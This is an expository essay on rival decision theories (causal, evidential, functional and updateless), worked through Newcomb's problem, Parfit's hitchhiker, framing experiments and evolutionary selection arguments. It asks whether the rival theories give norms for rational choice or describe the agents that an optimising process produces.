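# Should decision theory say how agents ought to act, or how optimised agents do act?

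## What do rival decision theories disagree about?

Decision theory is the study of choice, especially by agents who are unsure what their acts will lead to. Its normative branch concerns which choices are rational, given an agent's beliefs and goals. Its descriptive branch concerns how agents actually choose, whether they are people or the products of an optimising process such as natural selection or training. The leading normative theories agree about most everyday choices. They disagree about a small family of problems that involve a predictor, which is a person, mechanism or process that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice before she makes it. The best known is Newcomb's problem.

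Evolution or training might produce agents that do very well in problems that involve predictors by choosing in a way that some normative theory counts as irrational. It is then unclear whether a decision theory should describe how these agents choose or supply the standard for judging their choices.

### Expected utility

The rival theories share most of their framework. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. According to all the theories below, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

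Take the student in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Wolfgang Schwarz, who is wondering whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are these:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She has fun instead | 5 | −2 |

She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and having fun is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

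Studying makes the student more likely to pass, so she shouldn't choose fun just because it is better whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Fun seems to dominate studying, but dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the act. The two oldest rivals in the field disagree about what "independent" means here. One camp requires that the act have no causal influence on the state, while the other requires that it carry no evidence about the state. The disagreement makes no difference for the student, since studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one.

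### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which it makes a large difference, and Nozick (1969) introduced the case to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

You face two boxes, a transparent one holding k = 1,000 dollars and an opaque one holding either M = 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. Nothing you do now can change what is inside. Her forecasts are right with probability p, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. You know all this, you care only about money, and your utility is linear in dollars.

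| | She forecast one-boxing | She forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | M | 0 |
| You take both boxes | M + k | k |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that you do it. If you one-box, the million is there provided the predictor was right, which has probability p, so one-boxing is worth pM. If you two-box, you get the thousand for certain, and you also get the million if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Two-boxing is therefore worth (1 − p)M + k.

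Under EDT, one-boxing wins when pM > (1 − p)M + k, which rearranges to p > 1/2 + k/2M. With the sums above, that is p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to beat a coin toss by just over 0.05 percentage points. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If the transparent box held 100,000 dollars, the threshold would be 0.55.

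Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Your choice today cannot affect whether somebody filled a box yesterday, so CDT uses the same credence (degree of belief) q that the box is full for both options. One-boxing is then worth qM, and two-boxing is worth q(M + k) + (1 − q)k = qM + k. Two-boxing is better by k, whatever the value of q. The predictor's accuracy p does not appear in the calculation. Two-boxing is therefore better even if the predictor is certain to be right, a point for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites the philosopher Howard Sobel.

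A causal decision theorist who knows herself well expects to two-box, and expects the predictor to have foreseen it. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, her probability q that the opaque box is full will be about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, as EDT does. They disagree about the value of one-boxing, the option she is about to reject. She values it at 10,000 dollars, because the box is probably empty and her choice can't change that. EDT values it at 990,000 dollars, because learning that she had one-boxed would raise her probability that the box is full to 0.99.

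Both sides ask "how likely is the million if I one-box?", but they interpret the "if" differently. Under EDT, it expresses ordinary conditional probability: among the possibilities in which I one-box, what proportion have a full box? Under CDT, the question is how likely it is that the box would be full if I were to one-box. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using this second sense in a 1972 letter. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, distinguishing two quantities that an agent might maximise: the value of an act as news, and its efficacy in getting her what she wants. CDT has several other formulations, which agree about Newcomb's problem.

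Schwarz illustrates the causal view with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it. The title of David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* is the one-boxers' taunt at two-boxers, who end up poorer. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, wrote that one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think the million either awaits them or does not, and that they have no choice in the matter. Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years without agreeing.

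### Choosing an output or a policy

A newer family of theories gives the same answer as EDT to Newcomb's problem, but for a different reason. These theories evaluate the agent's way of deciding, which may be used in more than one place.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. She chooses the output with the best expected result wherever that function is run or predicted. The paper gives the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7,336 if given 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor and the agent are related in roughly the same way. So when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she imagines her decision function returning "two-box" in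 the predictor's model of her as well as in her own head, and therefore a box that is probably empty. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, her expected payoff is 990,000 from one-boxing and 11,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

FDT does not copy every correlation that EDT does. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people like smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading of EDT you abstain, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Under CDT you smoke. So you do under FDT, because a lesion contains no model of your reasoning and would be just as likely whatever your decision function returned. (Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as badly confused and include it for its history. One defence of EDT is that an agent who notices her own craving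 already has the bad news, so that abstaining gains her nothing.)

The definition of FDT has a gap. It relies on asking what would happen if a function returned a different output, but a function's output is mathematically necessary, so this supposes something impossible, like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares take as given which facts depend on the function's output, and they call discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz, in a critical post, doubts that the impossible supposition is needed. He asks why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, which might be true.

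Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The algorithm considers every program it cares about that either calls it with that input or contains something logically equivalent to it, and picks the output that makes those programs run best. It never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has seen.

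Dai later changed the object of choice from a single output to a policy, a rule that sets what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation it may face. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why with an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of 10 or 20 dollars, but she gets nothing if a simulation of her that sees the other side chooses differently. If she chooses separately for each side of the coin, she may settle on 10 because she expects the simulation to do the same. Choosing a whole policy avoids this, because she then compares "10 on both sides" with "20 on both sides" and takes the 20.

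UDT and FDT differ mainly in how they work out what follows from an output or a policy. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares intervene on a diagram of dependencies, as many causal decision theorists do, whereas for UDT, Dai prefers to condition on the output as information, as in EDT. The two theories give the same verdict on every problem below.

Here E is expected value, U is utility, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed. EDT maximises E(U | a, x). CDT maximises E(U | do(a), x), where "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act from outside and recomputing only its causal effects. FDT maximises E(U | do(F(x) = a)), where F is the agent's decision function. The later form of UDT maximises E(U | π), where π is a policy.

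These formulas disagree in two ways. The first is over what varies with the choice: everything the choice is evidence for, everything it causes, or everything that depends on the same decision function. This makes no difference when the act is correlated only with things it causes, which is why nobody disputes the student's case. The second is over how to treat x, the agent's observations. Under CDT and EDT, the agent updates on what she has seen and then asks which act is best. Under UDT, she follows the policy that looked best before she saw anything. FDT reaches similar results by a different method. What the agent sees determines which of her function's outputs she is choosing, but she still gives weight to the cases in which she would have seen something else.

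### Three more problems

The prisoner's dilemma against a twin separates CDT from the other theories without involving a predictor. You and a psychological duplicate sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000 dollars, and if both defect, each gets 1,000. A lone defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with "my twin cooperates" in place of "the box is full". Under CDT you defect, because your choice has no effect on your twin's and defecting pays 1,000 more whatever she does. Under EDT you cooperate, because your cooperation is excellent evidence that she will cooperate too. Under FDT and UDT you cooperate because you are both running the same reasoning and so will make the same choice.

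EDT and CDT can disagree even if your partner is not exactly like you. In Schwarz's version with prison terms, you are 80 per cent confident that your partner will do as you do. If both of you confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Your expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if you confess, so under EDT you stay silent, whereas under CDT you confess.

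In the transparent Newcomb problem, you can see inside both boxes. The first holds a thousand dollars, and the second holds a million only if the predictor forecast that you would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full. Under CDT you take both, for 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. Under EDT you also take both, because you can see the million and your choice is no longer evidence about it. Under FDT and UDT you still leave the thousand. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and you take the thousand whenever the second box is empty. A policy of one-boxing when both are full is then worth 990,000 + 10 = 990,010 dollars on average, while a policy of two-boxing is worth 10,010 + 990 = 11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most people think two-boxing is the rational choice here.

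Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but feels different. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her 1,000 dollars from a cash machine when you get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you would pay. Dying would be as bad for you as losing 1,000,000 dollars. Once you are at the machine, you keep the money under CDT, since paying brings you nothing further. You also keep it under EDT, because you already know you are safe and paying would only be news that you are 1,000 dollars poorer. Under FDT and UDT you pay. If death counts as zero and the driver errs equally often in both directions, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 dollars. Some philosophers would pay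 the driver and yet take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life.

The table gives the verdicts of the standard formulations. Some refined versions of EDT, in which the agent takes account of her own inclinations before she chooses, lead her to two-box in Newcomb's original problem.

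| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, p above 0.5005 | Take both boxes | Take only the opaque box | Take only the opaque box |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Leave the 1,000 dollars |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |

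## What jobs can a decision theory do?

A verdict such as "take both boxes" might be a judgement on somebody's choice, advice to someone who is still choosing, or a forecast of what someone will do. People use decision theory for all three purposes and a few others. These uses are easier to tell apart with an ordinary bet than with Newcomb's problem, because CDT, EDT and their newer rivals agree about the bet.

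Suppose Ruth can have 240 dollars for certain or a 25 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars. The bet is worth 250 dollars on average, but she takes the 240, as most people do. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 84 per cent of 150 students made the same choice.

### Five uses and one refused bet

Whether Ruth chose well depends on her utilities, which may not increase in proportion to her money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the utility of money by the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. If Ruth has these utilities and owns 1,000 dollars, the bet is worth the same to her as a certain 189 dollars, and she is right to refuse it. If she owns 10,000 dollars, it is worth 241 dollars and she should have accepted. The bet becomes worth accepting when her wealth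 reaches about 8,800 dollars.

Modern theorists mostly leave the utilities to the agent and judge whether her choices fit together. A single refusal can hardly fail this test, since some utility function will make it the best option, but two choices together can. Tversky and Kahneman also asked their students to choose, at the same time, between losing 750 dollars for certain and a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and 87 per cent gambled. If Ruth gambles too, her two choices together give her a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. The options she turned down would have given her the same odds of winning 250 dollars or losing 750, which is ten dollars better in each outcome. Nobody who prefers more money to less can justify her pair of choices, yet 73 per cent of the students made it. When people saw the two combinations already added up, they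 always chose the better one.

Ruth might also consult a decision theory before she chooses. She would use the same formula as a critic who judges her afterwards, but she can apply it only to what she knows and believes. The critic may know that she overlooked a third option. The critic also doesn't have to care how she reasoned, because a criterion of rightness, which is a claim about what makes a decision rational, may differ from the best decision procedure for someone in her position.

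A decision theory can also help Ruth do better than she would unaided, given her limited time and attention. The students' answers suggest simple advice, which is to add simultaneous bets together before choosing. But this doesn't settle which choice to change. She could accept the first bet if she is bold, or take the certain loss if she is cautious, and either change would remove the inconsistency. So an adviser has to know what she wants. Buchak's survey chapter *Decision Theory* makes this point with a buyer who would add 200 dollars to the price of a car to get a radio, but wouldn't pay 200 dollars to have one installed later. If he wants the money more than the radio, paying for the radio when he buys the car goes against his desires.

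A theorist can also use the formula to infer what someone wants from what they choose. If Ruth cares equally about every dollar, her refusal shows that she puts her chance of winning below 24 per cent. If she believes the stated 25 per cent, it shows that gaining 240 dollars gives her more than a quarter of the utility of gaining 1,000. This one choice can't show which explanation is right, but Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how to separate them with further choices. We could ask Ruth whether she would rather have 1,000 dollars depend on this bet or on drawing a spade from a shuffled pack. The prize is the same in both cases, so if she is indifferent, she thinks the two equally likely, and her utilities explain her refusal. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later made this kind of inference part of a general account of how we understand other people. Lewis held that it is close to true by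 definition that rational agents maximise expected utility, given their beliefs and desires.

Finally, someone may only want to forecast Ruth's choices. Tversky and Kahneman used prospect theory for this, having designed it to fit people's actual behaviour. A person first simplifies and frames the problem, then values each outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the last, and losses weigh more than equal gains. The person also replaces probabilities with decision weights. In a toy version, the value of a gain is its square root, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and the probabilities are left alone. The certain 240 then scores 15.5 against 7.9 for the bet, while the certain loss scores −54.8 against −47.4 for the gamble. The formula therefore predicts both of Ruth's choices, even though nobody can justify the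 combination.

### Could one theory do everything?

Buchak sorts these jobs into three uses: normative (judging and guiding), interpretive (inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour) and descriptive. Interpretation and description are easy to confuse because both concern real agents. Suppose Ruth predictably makes a mistake whenever someone presents a choice as a loss. A descriptive theorist includes the mistake in her model, but an interpreter leaves it out because it misrepresents what Ruth wants. The interpreter looks for the coherent set of preferences closest to Ruth's actual ones and infers Ruth's beliefs and desires from that set.

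Interpretation therefore depends on having the right normative theory. In Buchak's view, to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and an interpreter needs to know what would count as succeeding. Buchak thinks maximising expected utility is only one of several permissible ways to connect beliefs and desires to choices, and that an agent may also give weight to features such as how bad the worst outcome is. If so, Ruth could rationally refuse the bet while valuing every dollar equally, and an interpreter who assumed she maximises expected utility would mistake her caution for a sign that she values each extra dollar less than the last.

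José Luis Bermúdez drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in his 2009 book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. Buchak (2009), in a review with the same title, sets out his argument and objects to part of it. Bermúdez divides the jobs into guiding action, assessing it, and explaining and predicting it.

| What someone wants to do | Buchak's classification | Bermúdez's classification |
|---|---|---|
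| Judge a choice | Normative | Assessment |
| Decide what to do | Normative | Action guidance |
| Help an imperfect agent improve | Normative, aided by interpretive | No separate role |
| Read beliefs and desires off behaviour | Interpretive | Explanation and prediction |
| Forecast behaviour | Descriptive | Explanation and prediction |

He argues that the formal core of decision theory is useless until we answer three questions about it, and that no set of answers suits more than one job.

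The jobs a decision theory can do depend partly on what utility measures. If Ruth's utilities merely summarise her choices, she can check those choices for consistency, but a critic has no grounds for faulting her in a new situation, and nobody can explain her choices by citing a summary of them. If her utilities instead measure how good the outcomes really are, a critic can fault her. But Ruth has to act on her beliefs about what is good, so the real goodness of an outcome can neither guide her nor explain what she does.

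Criticising an agent and predicting her also require different things when two descriptions pick out the same outcome. A critic will want Ruth to treat her bets alike whether they are presented separately or combined. Anyone predicting her choices has to distinguish the two presentations, because she does. Bermúdez also discusses the philosopher Frederic Schick's example of a surgeon who gives different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", although the patient is the murderer.

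Suppose Ruth decides in the morning to accept the next favourable bet, but loses her nerve when the offer comes. A critic or a forecaster can treat her as one agent all day and hold her to her plan. But when she chooses, only her present preferences can move her. If they include a wish to honour the plan, she is just following her present preferences, and if they don't, it is hard to see why she would defer to it. Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position when she reaches the cash machine.

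Bermúdez rejects the natural response of using a different version of the theory for each job, because he thinks the jobs are inseparable. In his view, we ought to make our beliefs and desires obey the theory's axioms only because we use those beliefs and desires to deliberate, so a theory that can't guide deliberation has no authority as a standard. He also thinks whatever makes a theory useful in deliberation would make it a good explanation of rational behaviour. He concludes that no version can do any of the jobs.

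Buchak finds it mostly convincing that no single version of decision theory can do every job, but she thinks that two of Bermúdez's claims undermine each other: that the jobs conflict, and that a theory can't be fit for one without being fit for the others. To show that the jobs conflict, Bermúdez allows a critic to fault things that Ruth can't deliberate about, such as how she has set up the problem. If such criticism is legitimate, a standard can have authority over her without guiding her. If it isn't, assessment covers only what she does with the facts available to her, and some versions that can guide her can also assess her. Bermúdez even grants that a theory with Schick's multiple descriptions could guide action without being fit for assessment, which contradicts the second claim. Buchak prefers the first option, that a standard can extend further than guidance does.

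This seems right. If so, Bermúdez shows only that someone who uses decision theory for a different job may have to change what she means by "utility" and "outcome". His three questions arise for both CDT and EDT, and the conflict between the jobs doesn't suggest that CDT suits one job and EDT another.

### Can a standard also describe people?

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived expected utility from postulates about preference. The first requires a person's preferences to put all acts in a single order, so that she never prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f. Savage pointed out that one can read it either as a prediction about the behaviour of people or animals, or as a criterion of consistency like those of logic.

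Logic, like decision theory, can be read as a description of how people think or as a standard for how they should think. People tend to believe the consequences of what they already believe, so logic works as a rough psychology. But nobody believes everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics. Someone who did would know the ten-thousandth digit of π without calculating it. Savage called his postulates, read as predictions, a "crude and shallow empirical theory" that is practical within limits. He mainly wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he couldn't refute somebody who broke the postulates as a matter of taste. He could only report that when he caught himself with circular preferences, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences.

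Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a theory acceptable both as a standard for choice and as a description of it "appears unrealizable". Other theorists had tried to keep a single theory by dropping the axioms people break and counting their behaviour as rational. This is an option for axioms that thoughtful people dispute, such as the rule that a state of the world in which two options give the same result should make no difference to the choice between them. It doesn't work for dominance, which Ruth's pair of choices violates, or for invariance, the principle that redescribing the same options shouldn't change anyone's preference. People violate invariance too. Respondents comparing surgery and radiation for lung cancer were more likely to choose radiation if they read the statistics as death rates instead of survival rates, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.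 A theory that permits these choices is unfit to be a standard, but people do make them, so a theory that excludes them is inaccurate as a description.

This conflicts with Savage less than it might seem, because he expected people to depart from his postulates, called those departures mistakes, and was satisfied with rough predictions. In *Savage Revisited*, Glenn Shafer (1986) attacks Savage more directly. He argues that the normative case for the postulates itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so we cannot dismiss the evidence as irrelevant to how we ought to choose.

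Economists also expected people to fit the theory because people learn from experience and competition drives out those who choose badly. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that both things happen, but only under certain conditions. Learning needs quick and accurate feedback, but the results of important decisions often come late, and people rarely find out what another choice would have brought. Racetrack bettors are practised and well motivated, yet they underrate the favourite's chance of coming second or third by enough that others can profit from the mistake. So learning and competition do not guarantee that actual people choose rationally, though one can still ask what these processes would produce under suitable conditions.

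### What would an optimising process produce?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) treats the field as a study of people's choices. Descriptive questions can also be about optimised agents, such as what sort of chooser natural selection, training or a competitive market would produce. Students' answers in choice experiments are poor evidence about this. A theorist needs a model of the optimising process, including what it rewards and in which environment.

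In "Decision theory as a branch of evolutionary theory" (1987), William Cooper tried to derive Savage's postulates from biology, without presupposing that organisms are rational. In *The Evolutionary Derivation of Decision Logic* (2009), he works again from the strategies that organisms follow over their life histories to the classical theory of choice under uncertainty. His theorem, as stated in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (2009), is that "organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to Savage's postulates". A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants with a different strategy can't displace it.

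A simple version shows why such a result is plausible. Suppose that selection favours the strategy with the most expected offspring. Expected numbers of offspring fall in a single order, so the choices of an organism that always picks the option with the larger number put its options in a single order too, as Savage's first postulate requires. An expected number is a sum over the possible states of the world, so a state in which two options yield equally many offspring adds the same amount to both sums and can't affect which is larger. The organism's choices therefore also satisfy Savage's postulate about irrelevant states. Offspring take the place of utility, and the frequencies of the states take the place of degrees of belief, without the organism having to calculate anything.

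A lot depends on the premise about expected offspring. Suppose an animal faces Ruth's choice, with one offspring for every 100 dollars. It can have an average of 2.4 offspring with no risk, or take a 25 per cent chance of having ten. If the population is large and each animal's luck is independent, the animals that gamble multiply by 2.5 in each generation and the cautious ones by 2.4. After 100 generations, starting from equal numbers, there are about 59 gamblers for every cautious animal. But if the gamblers all succeed or fail together, depending on the weather, they die out in the first bad year.

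Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, shows that this difference is general. In a fixed environment, selection favours types that maximise expected utility. In a random one, it favours types that are less averse to individual risk than to risk shared by the whole population, and these types may even choose dominated gambles. In the example, selection favours animals that take an independent 24.5 per cent chance of ten offspring over those that take a shared 25 per cent chance, even though this choice would be a mistake if judged by the animal's own prospects.

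Cooper took such divergences as a reason to change the theory of rationality. His later paper, *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice*, proposes that evolutionary theory should supply a more general account of rationality, and so reduce the theory of rational choice to biology. This proposal goes well beyond describing organisms and needs the further premise that what selection favours is also rational, which no theorem about populations can establish.

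In *Selection Theorems*, an AI alignment post, Wentworth (2021) asks the same kind of question about any selection process, including machine-learning training and economic competition. A selection theorem describes the kinds of agent that such a process will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants these theorems to establish what parts an agent has, such as a goal or a model of the world, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts correspond to the underlying physical system. A typical theorem assumes some of this and derives the rest.

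His main illustration is the coherence theorems. They show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some probabilities. They assume that the environment is already divided into bets with specified outcomes, and that the agent interacts with it only through those bets. They derive the utility function and the probabilities only in the sense that the agent behaves as if she had them. Selection doesn't appear in the proofs. To bring it in, one has to add the assumption that some process will replace a dominated strategy with the one that dominates it, other things being equal. For example, a firm that kept traders according to their total winnings would tend to replace Ruth with somebody who made the opposite pair of choices, but only if its traders faced such bets.

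Wentworth doesn't think the coherence theorems fit real agents well. For instance, if an agent has internal states that affect her preferences, she can avoid dominated strategies without having a single utility function. She may balance several, as long as she never misses a chance to do better by one without doing worse by any other. A reader's review beneath the post adds that people don't have the preferences the theorems assume, which never change and rank every pair of options. In another comment, the researcher Linda Linsefors suggests that her joint work on learning in Newcomb-like environments is a selection theorem, and Wentworth agrees.

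### Two meanings of "an ideal agent"

Sentences like "An ideal agent would take the bet" can mean two things, depending on which of these lines of inquiry they belong to. This one may mean that a perfectly rational agent with Ruth's beliefs and goals would take the bet, which is false if Ruth has Bernoulli's utilities and 1,000 dollars. It may also mean that the agent who does best under some process of selection would take it. That is true if the process is a firm that keeps the traders with the highest average winnings over many independent bets, since accepting brings in 250 dollars on average and refusing brings in 240. The normative claim depends on Ruth's goals and on what rationality requires, while the descriptive claim depends on what the firm rewards, which bets its traders meet and which other traders it could hire.

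Here the two claims differ because Ruth's utilities differ from the firm's score. In Newcomb's problem the claims can differ even when the agent's utilities and the process's score both depend only on dollars. A process might put agents through the problem with a reliable predictor and keep those who leave with the most money. "An ideal agent takes one box" could then be a true statement about which agents the process keeps, whatever actual evolution or training would do. One-boxers and two-boxers could agree on every fact about selection and still disagree about which choice is rational. Two-boxers say, as Buchak reports, that the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational. One-boxers answer that rationality ought to lead to the outcome one prefers.

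## Is each theory right under some meaning of "should"?

If one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about every fact and still disagree about which choice is rational, perhaps they disagree only about a word. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, recalls an example of such a dispute from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping it between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. James thought that this distinction left nothing to argue about.

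Someone could treat "should" in the same way:

1. "Should I take one box or both?" can ask several things, including which act would cause the best outcome, which act would be the best news, and which policy would have done best if I had adopted it before the prediction.
2. CDT gives the right answer to the question about causes, EDT to the question about news, and UDT and FDT to the question about policies.
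3. Right answers to different questions don't contradict one another.
4. When supporters of these theories disagree about what someone should do, they are only answering different questions.
5. So the theories don't contradict one another, and each is right under some meaning of "should".

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. It is easy to find three questions with three right answers, but harder to show that the rival theorists were only ever arguing about those questions.

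### Three questions about the same boxes

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The answers are then as follows.

| Question | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full |
|---|---|---|
| Which act causes more? | Taking both, by 1,000 dollars | Taking both, by 1,000 dollars |
| Which act would be the best news? | Taking only the opaque box (990,000 dollars against 11,000) | Taking both (1,001,000 dollars against 1,000,000) |
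| Which policy would have done best if adopted before the prediction? | Taking only the opaque box (990,000 dollars against 11,000) | Leaving the thousand (990,010 dollars against 11,000) |

The questions about news and policies have the same answer in Newcomb's original problem and come apart only once you can see the million.

All sides can accept the whole table. A causal decision theorist can accept even the bottom row, because adopting a one-boxing policy before the prediction would have caused the predictor to fill the box. She may well wish she had adopted it, and denies only that this gives her a reason to leave a thousand dollars behind now.

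The question about policies doesn't quite capture UDT and FDT. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, you couldn't have adopted a policy in time, but under FDT you still one-box. A better question is which policy goes with the best results wherever someone runs or predicts it. A causal decision theorist can accept the answer to that question too and still take both boxes.

### Is the dispute about updating a dispute about language?

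Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts part of this argument. He separates two disagreements that people tend to treat as one. The first is between causal and evidential theories. The second is over whether an agent should be updateless, meaning that she keeps following the policy that looked best before she saw her current evidence. A person's view on one doesn't determine her view on the other. For instance, Christiano describes Yudkowsky as updateless but on the causal side.

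Christiano thinks the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic. Researchers interested in building machines ask how a machine should decide, and he expects nearly everyone, including causal decision theorists, to give an updateless answer. Philosophers more often ask what it is right for someone to do when they are already looking at the boxes. In his view, the two groups differ over which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". This doesn't trouble him much, because communities that rarely need to talk to each other can get by with different vocabularies.

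His own example of updateless reasoning is an everyday one. Suppose a friend has told you something in confidence and you could do some good by passing it on. If you were known to pass on secrets, your friend would never have told you. You can accept both facts and feel that the first is a reason to tell and the second a reason not to.

He doesn't say the same about causal and evidential theories, where he thinks people are simply uncertain. The two disputes may deserve different treatment because updating and updateless agents rely on different information. Before seeing the transparent boxes, a supporter of EDT would have chosen the same policy as a supporter of UDT, so we can read their later verdicts as answers from two points in time. In Newcomb's original problem, however, CDT and EDT give opposite verdicts at the same moment and on the same information.

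Christiano thinks that some of the disagreement even about updatelessness concerns facts. When Parfit's hitchhiker is at the cash machine, she might wonder whether she is really there or the driver is only imagining her to work out whether she would pay. If she is imaginary, her decision to pay could cause the driver to rescue the real traveller. With the sums used earlier, and provided she cares about the real traveller, a chance of about one in a thousand that she is imaginary would make paying worthwhile, even under CDT. This argument depends on whether imagined people can wonder about such things, which is a factual question rather than one about the meaning of "should".

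### Criteria and procedures

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, finds a different ambiguity, in the names of the theories. "CDT" can stand for a criterion of rightness or for a decision procedure, and he gives each its own label:

- **R_CDT** is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- **P_CDT** is the procedure of taking only those actions that are rational according to R_CDT.
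- **R_UDT** is the claim that an action is rational only if a certain procedure would have chosen it, namely the one that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently all her life.

Garfinkel suggests that philosophers who discuss CDT usually mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety usually mean P_CDT. R_CDT can favour a procedure other than P_CDT, because adopting a procedure is itself an act with effects. Suppose you expect to meet reliable predictors every week. Turning yourself into a one-boxer would make you much richer, so R_CDT implies that you should do it if you can. But it also implies that you act irrationally each time you then take one box. A philosopher who defends R_CDT and a programmer who refuses to use P_CDT therefore don't yet disagree. Garfinkel notes that the philosopher William MacAskill criticised Yudkowsky and Soares on these grounds, arguing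 that they were mostly looking for the best procedure, so their theory wasn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria.

This helps the several-senses argument by showing that one apparent conflict is a misunderstanding. But R_CDT and R_UDT are both criteria, and they do conflict. When you stand in front of two full transparent boxes, R_CDT implies that it is irrational to leave the thousand, while R_UDT implies that it is irrational to take it. Garfinkel therefore denies that the dispute is merely verbal and treats the two as competing claims. R_CDT is self-effacing, because it doesn't always recommend following P_CDT, and he counts this as some evidence against it. R_UDT conflicts with his "Don't Make Things Worse Principle", which is that it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse. Leaving the thousand definitely makes you a thousand dollars poorer.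 He finds this the more serious problem, though he admits that he can offer only his intuition in support.

Rob Bensinger, replying for the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that developed FDT, says that they too care mainly about the criterion. He points out that the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns which outputs an agent produces, not the mental steps that lead to them. He also thinks self-effacement is a bigger problem for CDT than Garfinkel allows. By CDT's own standard, someone who follows it should give it up altogether, not just add a few rules of thumb for applying it. A general policy of never making things worse also leads to worse results, costing an average of 979,010 dollars in the transparent problem.

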